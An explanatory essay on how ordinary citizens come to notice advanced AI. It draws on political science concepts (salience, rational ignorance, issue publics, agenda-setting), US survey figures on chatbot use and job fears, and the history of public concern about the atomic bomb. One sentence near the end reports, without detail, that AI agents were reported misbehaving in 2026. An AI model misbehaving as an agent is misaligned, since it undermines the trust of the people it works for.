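# Public attention to advanced AI and its competition with other civic priorities

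## What public attention means and why it is limited

Public attention is the time and thought that a population gives to a public question. A small number of people are paid to work on artificial intelligence (AI) and the rules for it. Everyone else encounters the subject between other activities, if at all. Since the mid-twentieth century, political scientists have studied how non-specialists come to follow some issues and ignore others. They mostly studied foreign policy, race and the economy, but their concepts apply fairly well to AI.

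Advanced AI means the most capable current AI systems and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. Current systems include the large models behind chatbots and "agents", which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Frontier questions are about what advanced AI can do, how dangerous it is and who should control it. Whether a school should let pupils use a chatbot for homework is also a question about AI, but a parent can form an opinion on it without knowing anything about the frontier.

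Transformative AI is a narrower idea, defined by its effects, whatever kind of machine produces them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", so that a system could qualify without matching people at everything. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, probably because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects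 of the Black Death and of both world wars.

Even with the chart, it is unclear which borderline cases the term covers. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that AI able to outperform people in a wide range of jobs might count, yet nobody has said how to tell whether the resulting change is "comparable" to an industrial revolution. The term is still in use, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) renamed the funder's whole AI program after it. If specialists cannot say where the threshold lies, a member of the public answering a survey is unlikely to have a settled view on it.

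Ordinary citizens here are people who may use AI but have no professional part in building, studying or governing it. A teacher who drafts lessons with a chatbot every evening counts, and so does a programmer at an insurance company, but a civil servant who writes AI rules does not.

### Awareness, concern, salience, priority and action

"Paying attention to AI" can mean at least five things, and a person can have some of them without the others. Awareness is knowing that the issue exists. Concern is how worried a person says they are when asked directly. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind without prompting. Priority is how high the person ranks it against other issues. Action is what they do about it, such as writing to a representative, giving money, going to a meeting or changing their vote.

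Marta, a hypothetical school-bus driver in Ohio, knows that several companies are trying to build machines more capable than people. When asked, she says this worries her quite a lot. She also thinks about it unprompted, for instance when her daughter is choosing a degree, or when a caller who sounds like her nephew asks for money. So she is aware of AI and concerned about it, and the issue is salient to her. But the county hospital is about to close its maternity ward, and her rent has gone up twice. She would most like the state legislature to deal with the hospital, then rent. She has never written a letter, donated money or chosen a candidate because of AI.

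A pollster who asks Marta only about worry will record that she is worried, and a campaigner who calls for volunteers will get no answer from her. Both measurements are correct, and they don't mean that she is confused.

Political scientists often use "salience" to mean importance as well, which causes confusion. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) argued that much of the research had failed to separate an issue's importance from the degree to which it is a problem. Importance is the weight the issue carries when a person judges politicians. The degree to which it is a problem is the gap between what the person wants and what they are getting. An issue must have both to be an important problem, so Wlezien multiplies them, and a person's most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

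Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Marta gives the hospital a weight of 0.5, rent 0.3 and AI 0.2, and scores each as a problem from 0 to 10. The hospital gets 6, rent 7 and AI 9. Multiplying each weight by its score gives 3.0, 2.1 and 1.8, so AI comes last although Marta scores it as the worst problem. Now suppose the ward stays open and rents fall, and those two scores drop to 1 and 3. Their products become 0.5 and 0.9, and AI moves to the top, though neither AI nor Marta's opinion of it has changed. An issue's priority can therefore change because other issues do, even when concern about it stays the same.

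The scheme assumes that people know what they want, so that there is a distance to measure, and this assumption fits AI awkwardly. Marta knows what she wants from a hospital, but she is much less sure what she wants from the companies building advanced AI, beyond wanting it to go well.

### Time, and the price of knowing more

The most obvious limit on public attention is time. Americans spent an average of 0.28 hours a day, about 17 minutes, on organizational, civic and religious activities in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure covers church services and club meetings as well as politics, and the average includes people who did none of these things. By the same measure, work took 3.32 hours and leisure and sports 5.16. Reading or watching the news would mostly count as leisure, so people could learn about public issues outside those 17 minutes. Still, the figure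 suggests how little time people leave for public causes when they arrange their days as they like. With five hours of leisure on average, most people could find time for AI policy, but they would have to take it from television, friends or sleep.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that a sensible person gathers information only as long as the next piece is worth more than the effort, mainly time, needed to get it. For a voter, information is worth having if it leads them to vote for the right party when they would otherwise have voted for the wrong one. But they gain from this only if their single vote decides the election, which almost never happens among millions of voters. Even a large gain multiplied by so small a chance is close to nothing, so a trivial amount of effort outweighs it. Downs concluded that political ignorance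 is mostly a reasonable response to life in a large democracy and has little to do with apathy. Economists call this rational ignorance.

Suppose Marta would need 20 hours of reading to judge which presidential candidate has the better AI policy, and that she values her time at $20 an hour. The reading would cost her $400. Suppose the better policy would be worth $10,000 to her personally, through work she keeps and fraud she avoids. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The paper used state-by-state forecasts from the week before the election to multiply the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied if it were.

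$10,000 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ $0.00017

So $400 of effort has an expected return of about a sixtieth of a cent. In the four states where a single vote was most likely to decide the election (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado), the chance was about 1 in 10 million, which raises the return to a tenth of a cent. At the average odds, the better policy would have to be worth $24 billion to Marta alone for the expected return to match her effort. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the candidates differ on AI and that 20 hours of reading would change her vote. The Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* explains how the answer changes for a voter who counts the benefit to all 300 million of her compatriots.

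Downs thought people would still learn some things, because every society provides a stream of what he called "free" information, such as talk with colleagues, a newspaper at the barber's, or the radio on the drive to work. People take this in without setting out to learn anything. Marta learned what she knows about AI this way, and on Downs's account the reasonable thing for her is to stop there. He allowed exceptions for people who enjoy being well informed, expect a very close election, or need the knowledge to sway other voters or lobby the government. Enjoyment probably explains why many amateurs follow every new AI model.

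If most voters understood an issue, governments would have to act on that understanding, and everyone with similar interests would benefit, including people who had never read about it. Each person therefore does best by leaving the reading to others, but if everyone does this, nobody benefits.

In *Ignorance Yes, Rational No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman accepts that voters are ignorant but denies that they choose to be because one vote is unlikely to decide an election. Friedman argues that people cannot have weighed those odds if the question has never crossed their minds. Economists themselves did not notice the relevance of those odds until 1957. Friedman is responding to the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who defends the theory of rational ignorance against the old objection that the same reasoning should keep people from voting at all. Somin answers that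 voting takes little effort and becoming informed takes a lot, so a voter who cares enough about the outcome may find it worthwhile to vote but not to become informed.

Friedman seems right about how people think, but much of Downs's argument holds anyway, because incentives can affect people who never calculate them. A driver who buys a bad car finds out within a month and reads more reviews next time, while a citizen who votes on a mistaken view of AI gets no such feedback. Friedman's objection still matters in practice, because someone who has considered AI policy and decided to skip it might respond to a shorter, easier explanation, but someone who does not know there is anything to decide will not look for one, however easy it is.

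### Issue publics and the attentive public

Hardly anyone follows all of politics, even among citizens who follow it closely. Science & Engineering Indicators, a US government series on science and the public, stated in its edition with 1997 data that all citizens, "including virtually all legislators", must choose a few areas in which to be informed enough to take part. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing in 2024 for the political science site Good Authority, cite psychological findings that people can think deeply about only a handful of issues at a time.

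The political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 essay on the beliefs of mass publics used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse concluded that many respondents knew too little about the question to have a real opinion, and that their answers varied at random from one interview to the next. A minority gave steady answers. Converse called such a minority an issue public, meaning the citizens who care about one issue enough to have a firm view and act on it. Across eight issues, no issue public clearly reached a majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than a fifth. The issue publics overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, but only loosely,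 so a person with firm views on race might have none on foreign aid.

Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, later developed a new method for identifying issue publics and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more specific than scholars had presumed. In Canada, Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, in *Municipal Issue Publics*, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 2025 about city politics and identified 32 separate issue publics, including one for snow removal. Forty-five percent of respondents named a municipal issue that they cared about deeply.

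Small groups of this kind can outweigh large, lukewarm majorities because their members are more likely to vote, give money and write letters. Good Authority gives this as part of the reason gun control, which most Americans support in polls, keeps failing in Congress. However, some researchers doubt that how important people say an issue is predicts how they vote. Marta may well belong to the issue public for the hospital, but she does not belong to the one for AI.

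A second, older concept is the attentive public, which Gabriel Almond introduced in *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950). It refers to the informed and interested minority who form the audience for debates among policy elites. Almond considered the rest of the public mostly indifferent. *The "Mood Theory"*, a 1970 article that tested his account, summarizes it as a claim that interest in foreign policy is generally low and swings sharply in a crisis. Political scientists have since largely rejected Almond's picture of a moody, erratic public but kept the idea of an attentive minority.

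Science & Engineering Indicators defined the idea so that a survey could measure it. A person belongs to the "attentive public" for an issue if they are highly interested in it, feel well informed about it and follow news about it to some degree. Those who are highly interested but do not feel well informed are the "interested public", and everyone else is the "residual public". In 1997, 14 percent of American adults, about 27 million people, were attentive to science and technology policy, compared with 5 percent for foreign policy and 4 percent for nuclear power. Because the test relies on people's own sense of being informed, it will include some people who wrongly believe they are well informed. It is still useful for anyone trying to reach the public about a technical subject. The newsletter of the National Association of Science Writers, NASW (2002), warned its readers that when they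 believed they were writing for the general public, they were probably writing for the attentive public.

### Advanced AI in public view, 2022 to 2026

People have come across a lot of information about AI in a short time without looking for it. These are some of the events that brought advanced AI to their attention.

- November 2022: OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an internet connection could try free of charge.
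- March 2023: OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Within days the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful for six months.
- May 2023: Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over the use of AI in scripts. In the same month leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
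- November 2023: The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days.
- August and September 2024: The European Union's AI Act entered into force. California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models.
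- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost, and US technology shares fell sharply.
- August 2025: The parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT.
- September and October 2025: California enacted a lighter safety law for frontier developers, SB 53. The Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, this time for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.
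- February 2026: India hosted the next in the series of summits that had begun at Bletchley Park, in New Delhi.
- November 2026: Americans voted in congressional elections after a campaign in which groups with money from AI companies and investors had backed candidates on both sides of the argument over regulation.

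## How people outside expert circles come to notice advanced AI

Most people come across advanced AI without setting out to learn about it. They try a chatbot, their employer buys one, a company applies to build a data center (a warehouse full of computers) at the edge of town, or somebody brings up the subject on television or in church. These routes reach different people, who see different parts of the subject through them. Most of the detailed figures come from the United States.

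### Using chatbots

In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used AI chatbots and 24 percent used them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 people. The overall figure for the summer of 2024 was 33 percent, but the comparison is rough because Pew had then asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and had asked only those who had heard of chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026, full report, footnote). ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, used by 44 percent of adults, compared with 24 percent for Google's Gemini and 6 percent for Anthropic's Claude.

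Many people also use AI without looking for it. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they did.

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 96 percent of respondents had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 33 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, but only to 48 percent in 2026. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction.

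For many Americans, AI is mainly something they type questions into. Someone who plans meals with a chatbot learns how well it plans meals, but little about what a similar model does when it works as an agent for several hours, and nothing about the models a company is still testing in private. Few people use chatbots to learn about politics, either. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 percent of adults had used one to get election information.

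### Changes at work

Work brings AI to people who would not have tried it on their own. In a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employed Americans, half used AI in their jobs, but only 13 percent used it daily, according to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*. About 41 percent said their organization had adopted AI tools. Among employees who have access to the tools but don't use them, 46 percent prefer the way they already work, and about four in ten have ethical or privacy objections, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement*.

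An employee can notice AI at work without using it, for instance when a colleague leaves and nobody replaces her. In organizations that had adopted AI, 27 percent of employees said it had disrupted their workplace, mostly by changing who worked there.

Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of US workers in August 2026 worried that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The figure was 13 percent when Gallup first asked in 2017. The question covers technology in general, so it also counts workers who are worried about robots. Worry about layoffs, shorter hours, lower wages and benefit cuts stayed roughly level over the same year, according to dpa-AFX's wire report on the survey, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. The rise is therefore unlikely to reflect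 only general gloom about the economy.

The fear has also spread to people who used to feel safe. The share of college graduates who have it rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and to 25 percent in 2026, close to the 29 percent among workers without degrees. Workers aged 18 to 44 are now much more likely to be worried than older workers, at 34 percent compared with 19 percent.

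Public concern about AI seems to have come before any large effect on jobs. dpa-AFX notes that AI's effect on total US employment was still modest in September 2026 and that unemployment was 4.1 percent, although there were signs of weaker hiring for junior workers in the most exposed occupations. People are also more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* cites a Pew survey in which 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In Gallup's February survey, only 18 percent of employees thought they were likely to lose their own job to AI or automation within five years. The time spans differ, so the gap is inexact, but it is large enough to suggest that many people expect AI to reduce jobs without expecting to lose their own, at least not soon.

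Retired people and most students do not learn about AI through work. At work, AI comes up as a question about employment, so a person who knows it only from the office may have thought hard about pay and very little about who controls the most capable systems.

### Whether use raises or lowers worry

Using AI might calm people, because they see its mistakes, or alarm them, because they see what it can do. The surveys contain evidence for both.

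Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57 percent against 28). But McClain (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults were the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves. Among people under 30, 48 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Employees of organizations that have adopted AI are also more pessimistic about their jobs. Of these employees, 23 percent think their job is likely to disappear within five years, five points above the figure for all employees.

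Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters around the start of March 2026. Those in households with incomes below $50,000 were among the least likely to find AI useful in daily life and among the most concerned that it would eventually take control of humans.

None of these patterns can show whether using AI causes worry or relieves it. Young people may worry because they have more working years ahead of them and are the ones looking for junior jobs. Figures for whole age groups also don't show whether the young people who use chatbots are the ones who worry, since the worry could be concentrated among those who avoid them. In organizations with AI, 23 percent of employees said their employer was letting people go, compared with 16 percent elsewhere, so layoffs may explain workers' fear better than the software does.

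The trend over time is more informative, though still weak. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025, and WOWO gives the latest figure as 52 percent. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) reports that the "more excited" share fell only from 11 to 9 percent between 2024 and 2026. Chatbot use rose by about 16 points over roughly the same period. If using a chatbot strongly changed how people felt about AI, in either direction, the national figures should have moved more. But use may reassure some people and frighten about as many others. To test this, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people access and later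 compare their worries with those of people without it.

Faverio and Kikuchi note that Americans were more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the question.

### News and agenda-setting

People learn about most frontier questions from the news, if at all. News coverage influences which issues people think are important, an effect called agenda-setting. This differs from persuasion because a newspaper can make readers think more about a war than about schools without changing anyone's mind about the war.

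The classic evidence comes from the 1968 American presidential election. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with what their news sources covered. They interviewed 100 registered voters who had not firmly decided how to vote, assuming these voters were the most open to campaign information. Each voter named the two or three main things they thought the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying.

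Over almost the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected stories from the nine sources that supplied nearly all the political news in town: five newspapers, two news magazines and two evening television broadcasts. They sorted the stories by issue and by prominence. A television story was "major", for example, if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was one of the first three in the broadcast. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in the news and the emphasis among voters was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

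Those correlations are less surprising than they look, because there were only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a high correlation is easier to get with five points than with fifty. The correlations for individual news sources were sometimes much lower, down to 0.30 for major stories.

McCombs and Shaw also checked a rival explanation, that people mostly notice news about their own side. If so, a Democrat's priorities should have matched the coverage of Democratic candidates better than the coverage as a whole. They made 24 such comparisons using the 45 voters who leaned toward a candidate, and in 18 the voters' priorities were closer to the coverage as a whole.

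They wrote that the correlations did not prove that coverage had caused the voters' priorities. Editors might have been following their readers, although none of the nine sources was based in Chapel Hill and five were national. Editors and voters might also both have been reacting to the same war and riots. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, judged the earlier evidence mixed and the direction of cause still in dispute. They therefore edited newscasts to carry more stories about a chosen problem and showed them to volunteers, who came to rate that problem as more important. This is much better evidence of cause, although volunteers watching for a researcher may pay closer attention than people at home.

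### Problems people meet and problems they hear about

Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that news coverage has the most influence on "unobtrusive" issues, which people rarely encounter themselves, and on issues that have not been in the news for long. People can check coverage of "obtrusive" issues against their own lives. A shopper knows that food has become expensive whether or not the evening news mentions it. Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, report that Zucker found coverage affected opinion on pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not on the cost of living, unemployment or crime.

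Winter and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Canada. They counted front-page stories in the *Toronto Star* in the six months before each of four Gallup polls and compared the counts with the share of Canadians who named each issue as the country's most important. Concern about national unity, which was then mostly a matter for Quebec, was higher after months with more stories about it. Concern about inflation matched only the coverage from the month before a poll, with no steady pattern for earlier months. They acknowledge that four polls are very few.

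They also treat unemployment as fairly unobtrusive, because it directly affects mainly the unemployed, whereas Zucker had classed it as obtrusive. Both classifications make sense, because whether people experience a problem directly depends on the person as well as the problem. For example, a translator who has lost half her clients to AI has experienced its effects on work directly, while a plumber may only have read about them.

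Job loss is still the AI issue people are most likely to experience directly, through their own work or a relative's. But direct experience can hardly explain all of the fear. Graduates' fear of job loss more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. If that fear was still ahead of actual job losses in 2026, many of those graduates were probably reacting to what they had read or to what they had seen ChatGPT do.

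Power bills are also a mixed case. A bill does not usually name data centers as a cause, and fuel prices, storm repairs and new power lines raise bills too. Marta, the school-bus driver in Ohio, would notice a higher bill on her own, but someone else, such as a reporter or a candidate, would have to connect it with AI.

A proposal for a nearby data center brings AI to people's attention much more directly. Suppose a company wants to build one on farmland along Marta's bus route. It will generally need permission from local officials, which involves an application, a notice and often a public hearing. Neighbors start asking about water, noise, tax breaks and electricity prices. Marta can now go to a meeting about AI ten minutes from home, where the officials may have the power to reject the project. Opponents of nuclear energy once gathered around power stations in a similar way. Some communities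 have put data centers to a vote.

A resident can take part in a local dispute over a data center without knowing what a frontier model is, and she is unlikely to learn it at the hearing. A data center looks much the same from the road whatever its computers are doing, and some do no AI work at all. Local officials decide about land, water and roads, but not normally about which models a company trains or how it tests them. Even if the resident wins the argument completely, the company could build the same data center in another county. People who live where no company wants to build are also unlikely to come to notice AI this way.

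Loss of control over AI is at the other extreme, because almost nobody outside the field has any experience of it. In the Fox News poll, 53 percent of voters said AI was not very useful or not at all useful in their daily lives, yet 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that it would eventually take control of humans. Few of them can have reached that view by using AI, so they must have got it from news, films or other people. On Zucker's account, coverage should have the most influence on issues like this. But a concern that depends on coverage may weaken when editors move on to something else. Zucker's point about time also suggests that coverage of AI had more influence in 2023, when the subject was fresh, than it will have in a few years.

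### Films, creators and people they know

Fiction described machines that turn on their makers long before anyone could use a chatbot. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI. The scholars thought these stories swung between extremes, from AI that solves every problem to AI that takes people's jobs or surpasses humanity and takes over. They thought stories about ordinary uses, such as housework, gardening and care for the elderly, were missing, partly because sensational stories attract more attention and advertising.

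Chubb and colleagues recorded what experts believed about stories. They make clear that they did not study the stories themselves, and they did not survey audiences. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. By 2026, only about one American in twelve thought first of robots or science fiction when AI was mentioned, although some of those people named *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a first association is a poor measure of influence, because someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still picture a disaster the way a film showed it.

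Social media creators, who build a following with their own videos, reach people who avoid the news. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *How social media creators shape mass politics* that 37 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly get news from creators. They ran a field experiment to test whether creators influence politics. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and from August to December 2024 they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five new creators.

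Some participants got recommendations for progressive creators who talked mostly about politics. Others got recommendations for creators who mostly covered topics like food or fashion and occasionally made a video about a policy issue. One comparison group got recommendations for creators who avoided politics, another got short text messages and emails on the same policy issues, and a third got nothing. Some participants could also earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the videos. The main results concern this group, because its members watched far more than those who received only recommendations.

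Participants who followed either kind of progressive creator learned more about politics and moved left on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with those who followed non-political creators. This effect is small, but larger than that of most campaign advertising. Those assigned the political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. There was no detectable effect on turnout, protest or other participation. The mostly non-political creators had about as much effect with far fewer political videos, perhaps because their followers trusted them more.

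Chmel and colleagues planned to measure the salience of progressive issues and predicted that it would rise. The main findings in their abstract and introduction cover changes in knowledge, opinions and votes but include no result for salience, so they do not show that creators decide which issues people care about. The policy videos were about climate change, democracy, the economy and health. A cooking channel that mentioned AI twice a year could plausibly persuade its viewers more per video than a channel about AI policy, but the experiment did not test this.

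In the "two-step flow" theory of the 1940s and 1950s, a few people follow the news and pass it on to everyone else. Political scientists once ascribed this role to better-informed neighbors, and online creators now fill it. Chmel and colleagues compare creators with the church leaders, union organizers and community activists who have long done the same. Friends and clergy can reach people who never look up AI policy and would scroll past an article about it. A congregation may also take a subject more seriously because its priest does. Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals in May 2025 that AI was one reason for his choice of name, which gave Catholic priests an obvious occasion to bring up AI.

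It is hard to measure how many people hear about AI by word of mouth, because people often forget who told them something. Details also get lost as a message passes from one person to the next. A researcher's warning about a specific test of a specific model may become "even the people building it are scared" after a reporter and then a relative have repeated it.

### Politicians and public warnings

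National politicians have said little in parliament about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages on the subject. Such speeches generally became more common from year to year, but even in 2026 they made up less than 1 percent of the total. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 percent were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, 22 percent to regulate or restrict it, 21 percent to train workers, and only 2 percent to compensate those who lost out.

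A citizen who followed only parliament would therefore hear mostly that AI is an opportunity, particularly from governing parties and the right. Radical left parties are the clearest exception. The count covers only AI and work, so it does not measure how often members of parliament discuss catastrophic risks. Few people watch parliamentary debates, and most politicians reach the public through the news or through actions more dramatic than a speech. In October 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers.

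Warnings by researchers and company leaders also depend on news coverage to reach the public. They are unusually persuasive when the speaker profits from the product, although listeners may equally suspect the company of advertising how powerful its models are. In 2026, there were reports of AI agents misbehaving, and several company leaders called for slower development. In an opinion piece that September, TechRadar complained that talk of AI ending humanity had "monopolized public discourse" while people were really worried about their jobs.

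That may be true, but it is one columnist's impression. Checking whether the reports drew more attention to AI would require a weekly count of news stories or searches from before the reports until after them, and nobody seems to have published one. Pew's awareness figures can't be used instead, because its latest survey dates from February. Gallup's August survey found more fear of job loss, but that fear had been rising for years and is different from worry about losing control of an AI system.

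Such a count should cover several months. In the Canadian study by Winter and colleagues, the number of people who named unemployment or national unity as the country's main problem matched front pages from four or five months earlier more closely than those from the month before the poll.

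## How earlier technologies became public concerns

Much like AI, the atomic bomb, pesticides, gene splicing and several other technologies became widely known long before most people could judge them. Pollsters recorded parts of this process. The best-known general account of how such concerns rise and fall comes from Anthony Downs, the economist who had earlier explained why voters stay ignorant.

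### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that Americans' sense of a domestic "crisis" mostly does not reflect changes in real conditions. He described a five-stage cycle in which interest in a problem rises, people grow bored, and the cycle repeats with the next problem. He was writing soon after the first Earth Day, in April 1970, when pollution had quickly become a leading national issue, and he wanted to know how long the interest would last.

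1. *The pre-problem stage.* A bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse now than they will be when the public notices.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events make people aware of the problem. They are alarmed, but also confident that the country can solve it fairly soon without much upheaval.
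3. *Realizing the cost of significant progress.* People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice, often because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers cause smog, for example, and they like driving.
4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others are simply bored. By then another issue is usually being discovered.
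5. *The post-problem stage.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and laws that date from the period of enthusiasm often survive, so the issue still gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

Downs thought a problem would go through this cycle only if it met three conditions. Most people must suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, or daily life would keep reminding them of it. The suffering must come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem must have no exciting qualities of its own, or must have lost them, because news has to compete with entertainment for an audience. Pollution met these conditions imperfectly, since nearly everyone could see or smell it. Power Line, a conservative blog that reads Downs's article as a forecast of environmentalism's decline, notes that he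 expected the environmental cycle to be longer than most.

Downs based the model on his own observations, without counting anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on the US government. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 times that officials created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between March 1933 and mid-1982, and sorted these events by policy area. Almost every area had at least one decade of clearly higher activity. Public works peaked in the 1930s, defense in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterward. That fits Downs's claim that a burst of attention creates institutions that outlast it. Some of the difference may be due to the unequal lengths of the periods, however, because their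 "1930s" started in 1933 and their "1970s" ran into 1982.

Peters and Hogwood also used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade. In four more, including the environment, government activity peaked a decade later. This modestly supports the idea that governments respond to attention, but a three-year surge of interest could vanish in a ten-year average. They also point out that some attention follows events such as wars, which do not end when the public tires of them.

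### The bomb, fallout and the test ban

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on national surveys from June and August 1946, timed to fall before and after the US Navy's test explosions at Bikini Atoll. By August, 98 percent of Americans had heard of the bomb. A third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for, although one of the main proposals of the day was to give it control of atomic weapons.

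Half of the respondents said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter said they were worried. Only about one in seven of the unworried said this was because there was no threat. The rest mostly said that worrying was useless, that they were busy, or that the problem belonged to scientists and officials. "I let the government worry about it," one told the interviewer. Another, who was picking apples at a dollar a bushel, saw no need to think about it.

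Many people expected other countries to have the atomic bomb fairly soon, yet kept reasoning as though the United States would always be the only country with it. Well over a third also thought American scientists would develop a defense in time.

Downs's scheme does not fit this well, because the dramatic event had passed and people had discovered the problem without much alarm. The alarm came about nine years later, and fallout caused much of it. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, began to show up in wheat and milk, which gave parents who had left the bomb to the government a reason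 to think about it.

Scientists such as Linus Pauling and Barry Commoner warned that fallout from nuclear tests could cause leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. In 1957 a group of peace activists and public figures started the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which lobbied and bought newspaper advertisements. One showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose advice millions of parents followed, looking down at a small girl with a worried frown. Novelists and film-makers also took up the subject, in works ranging from the serious *On the Beach* to a monster film about twelve-foot ants from a test site. The government also drew attention to the danger by promoting civil defense. After President Kennedy spoke about shelters in 1961, his administration distributed 35 million copies of a booklet on the subject.

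In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. Late that year, 77 percent wanted the existing pause in nuclear testing to continue. Boyer thinks the campaign against testing clearly increased public opposition to it, but that opposition also depended on relations with the Soviet Union, falling when tension rose and recovering when it eased.

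In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They could still test underground, as the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* explains. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which only about 13 percent opposed the treaty, but 21.5 percent of men and 47.3 percent of women had no opinion or had not heard of it.

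### The lull after 1963

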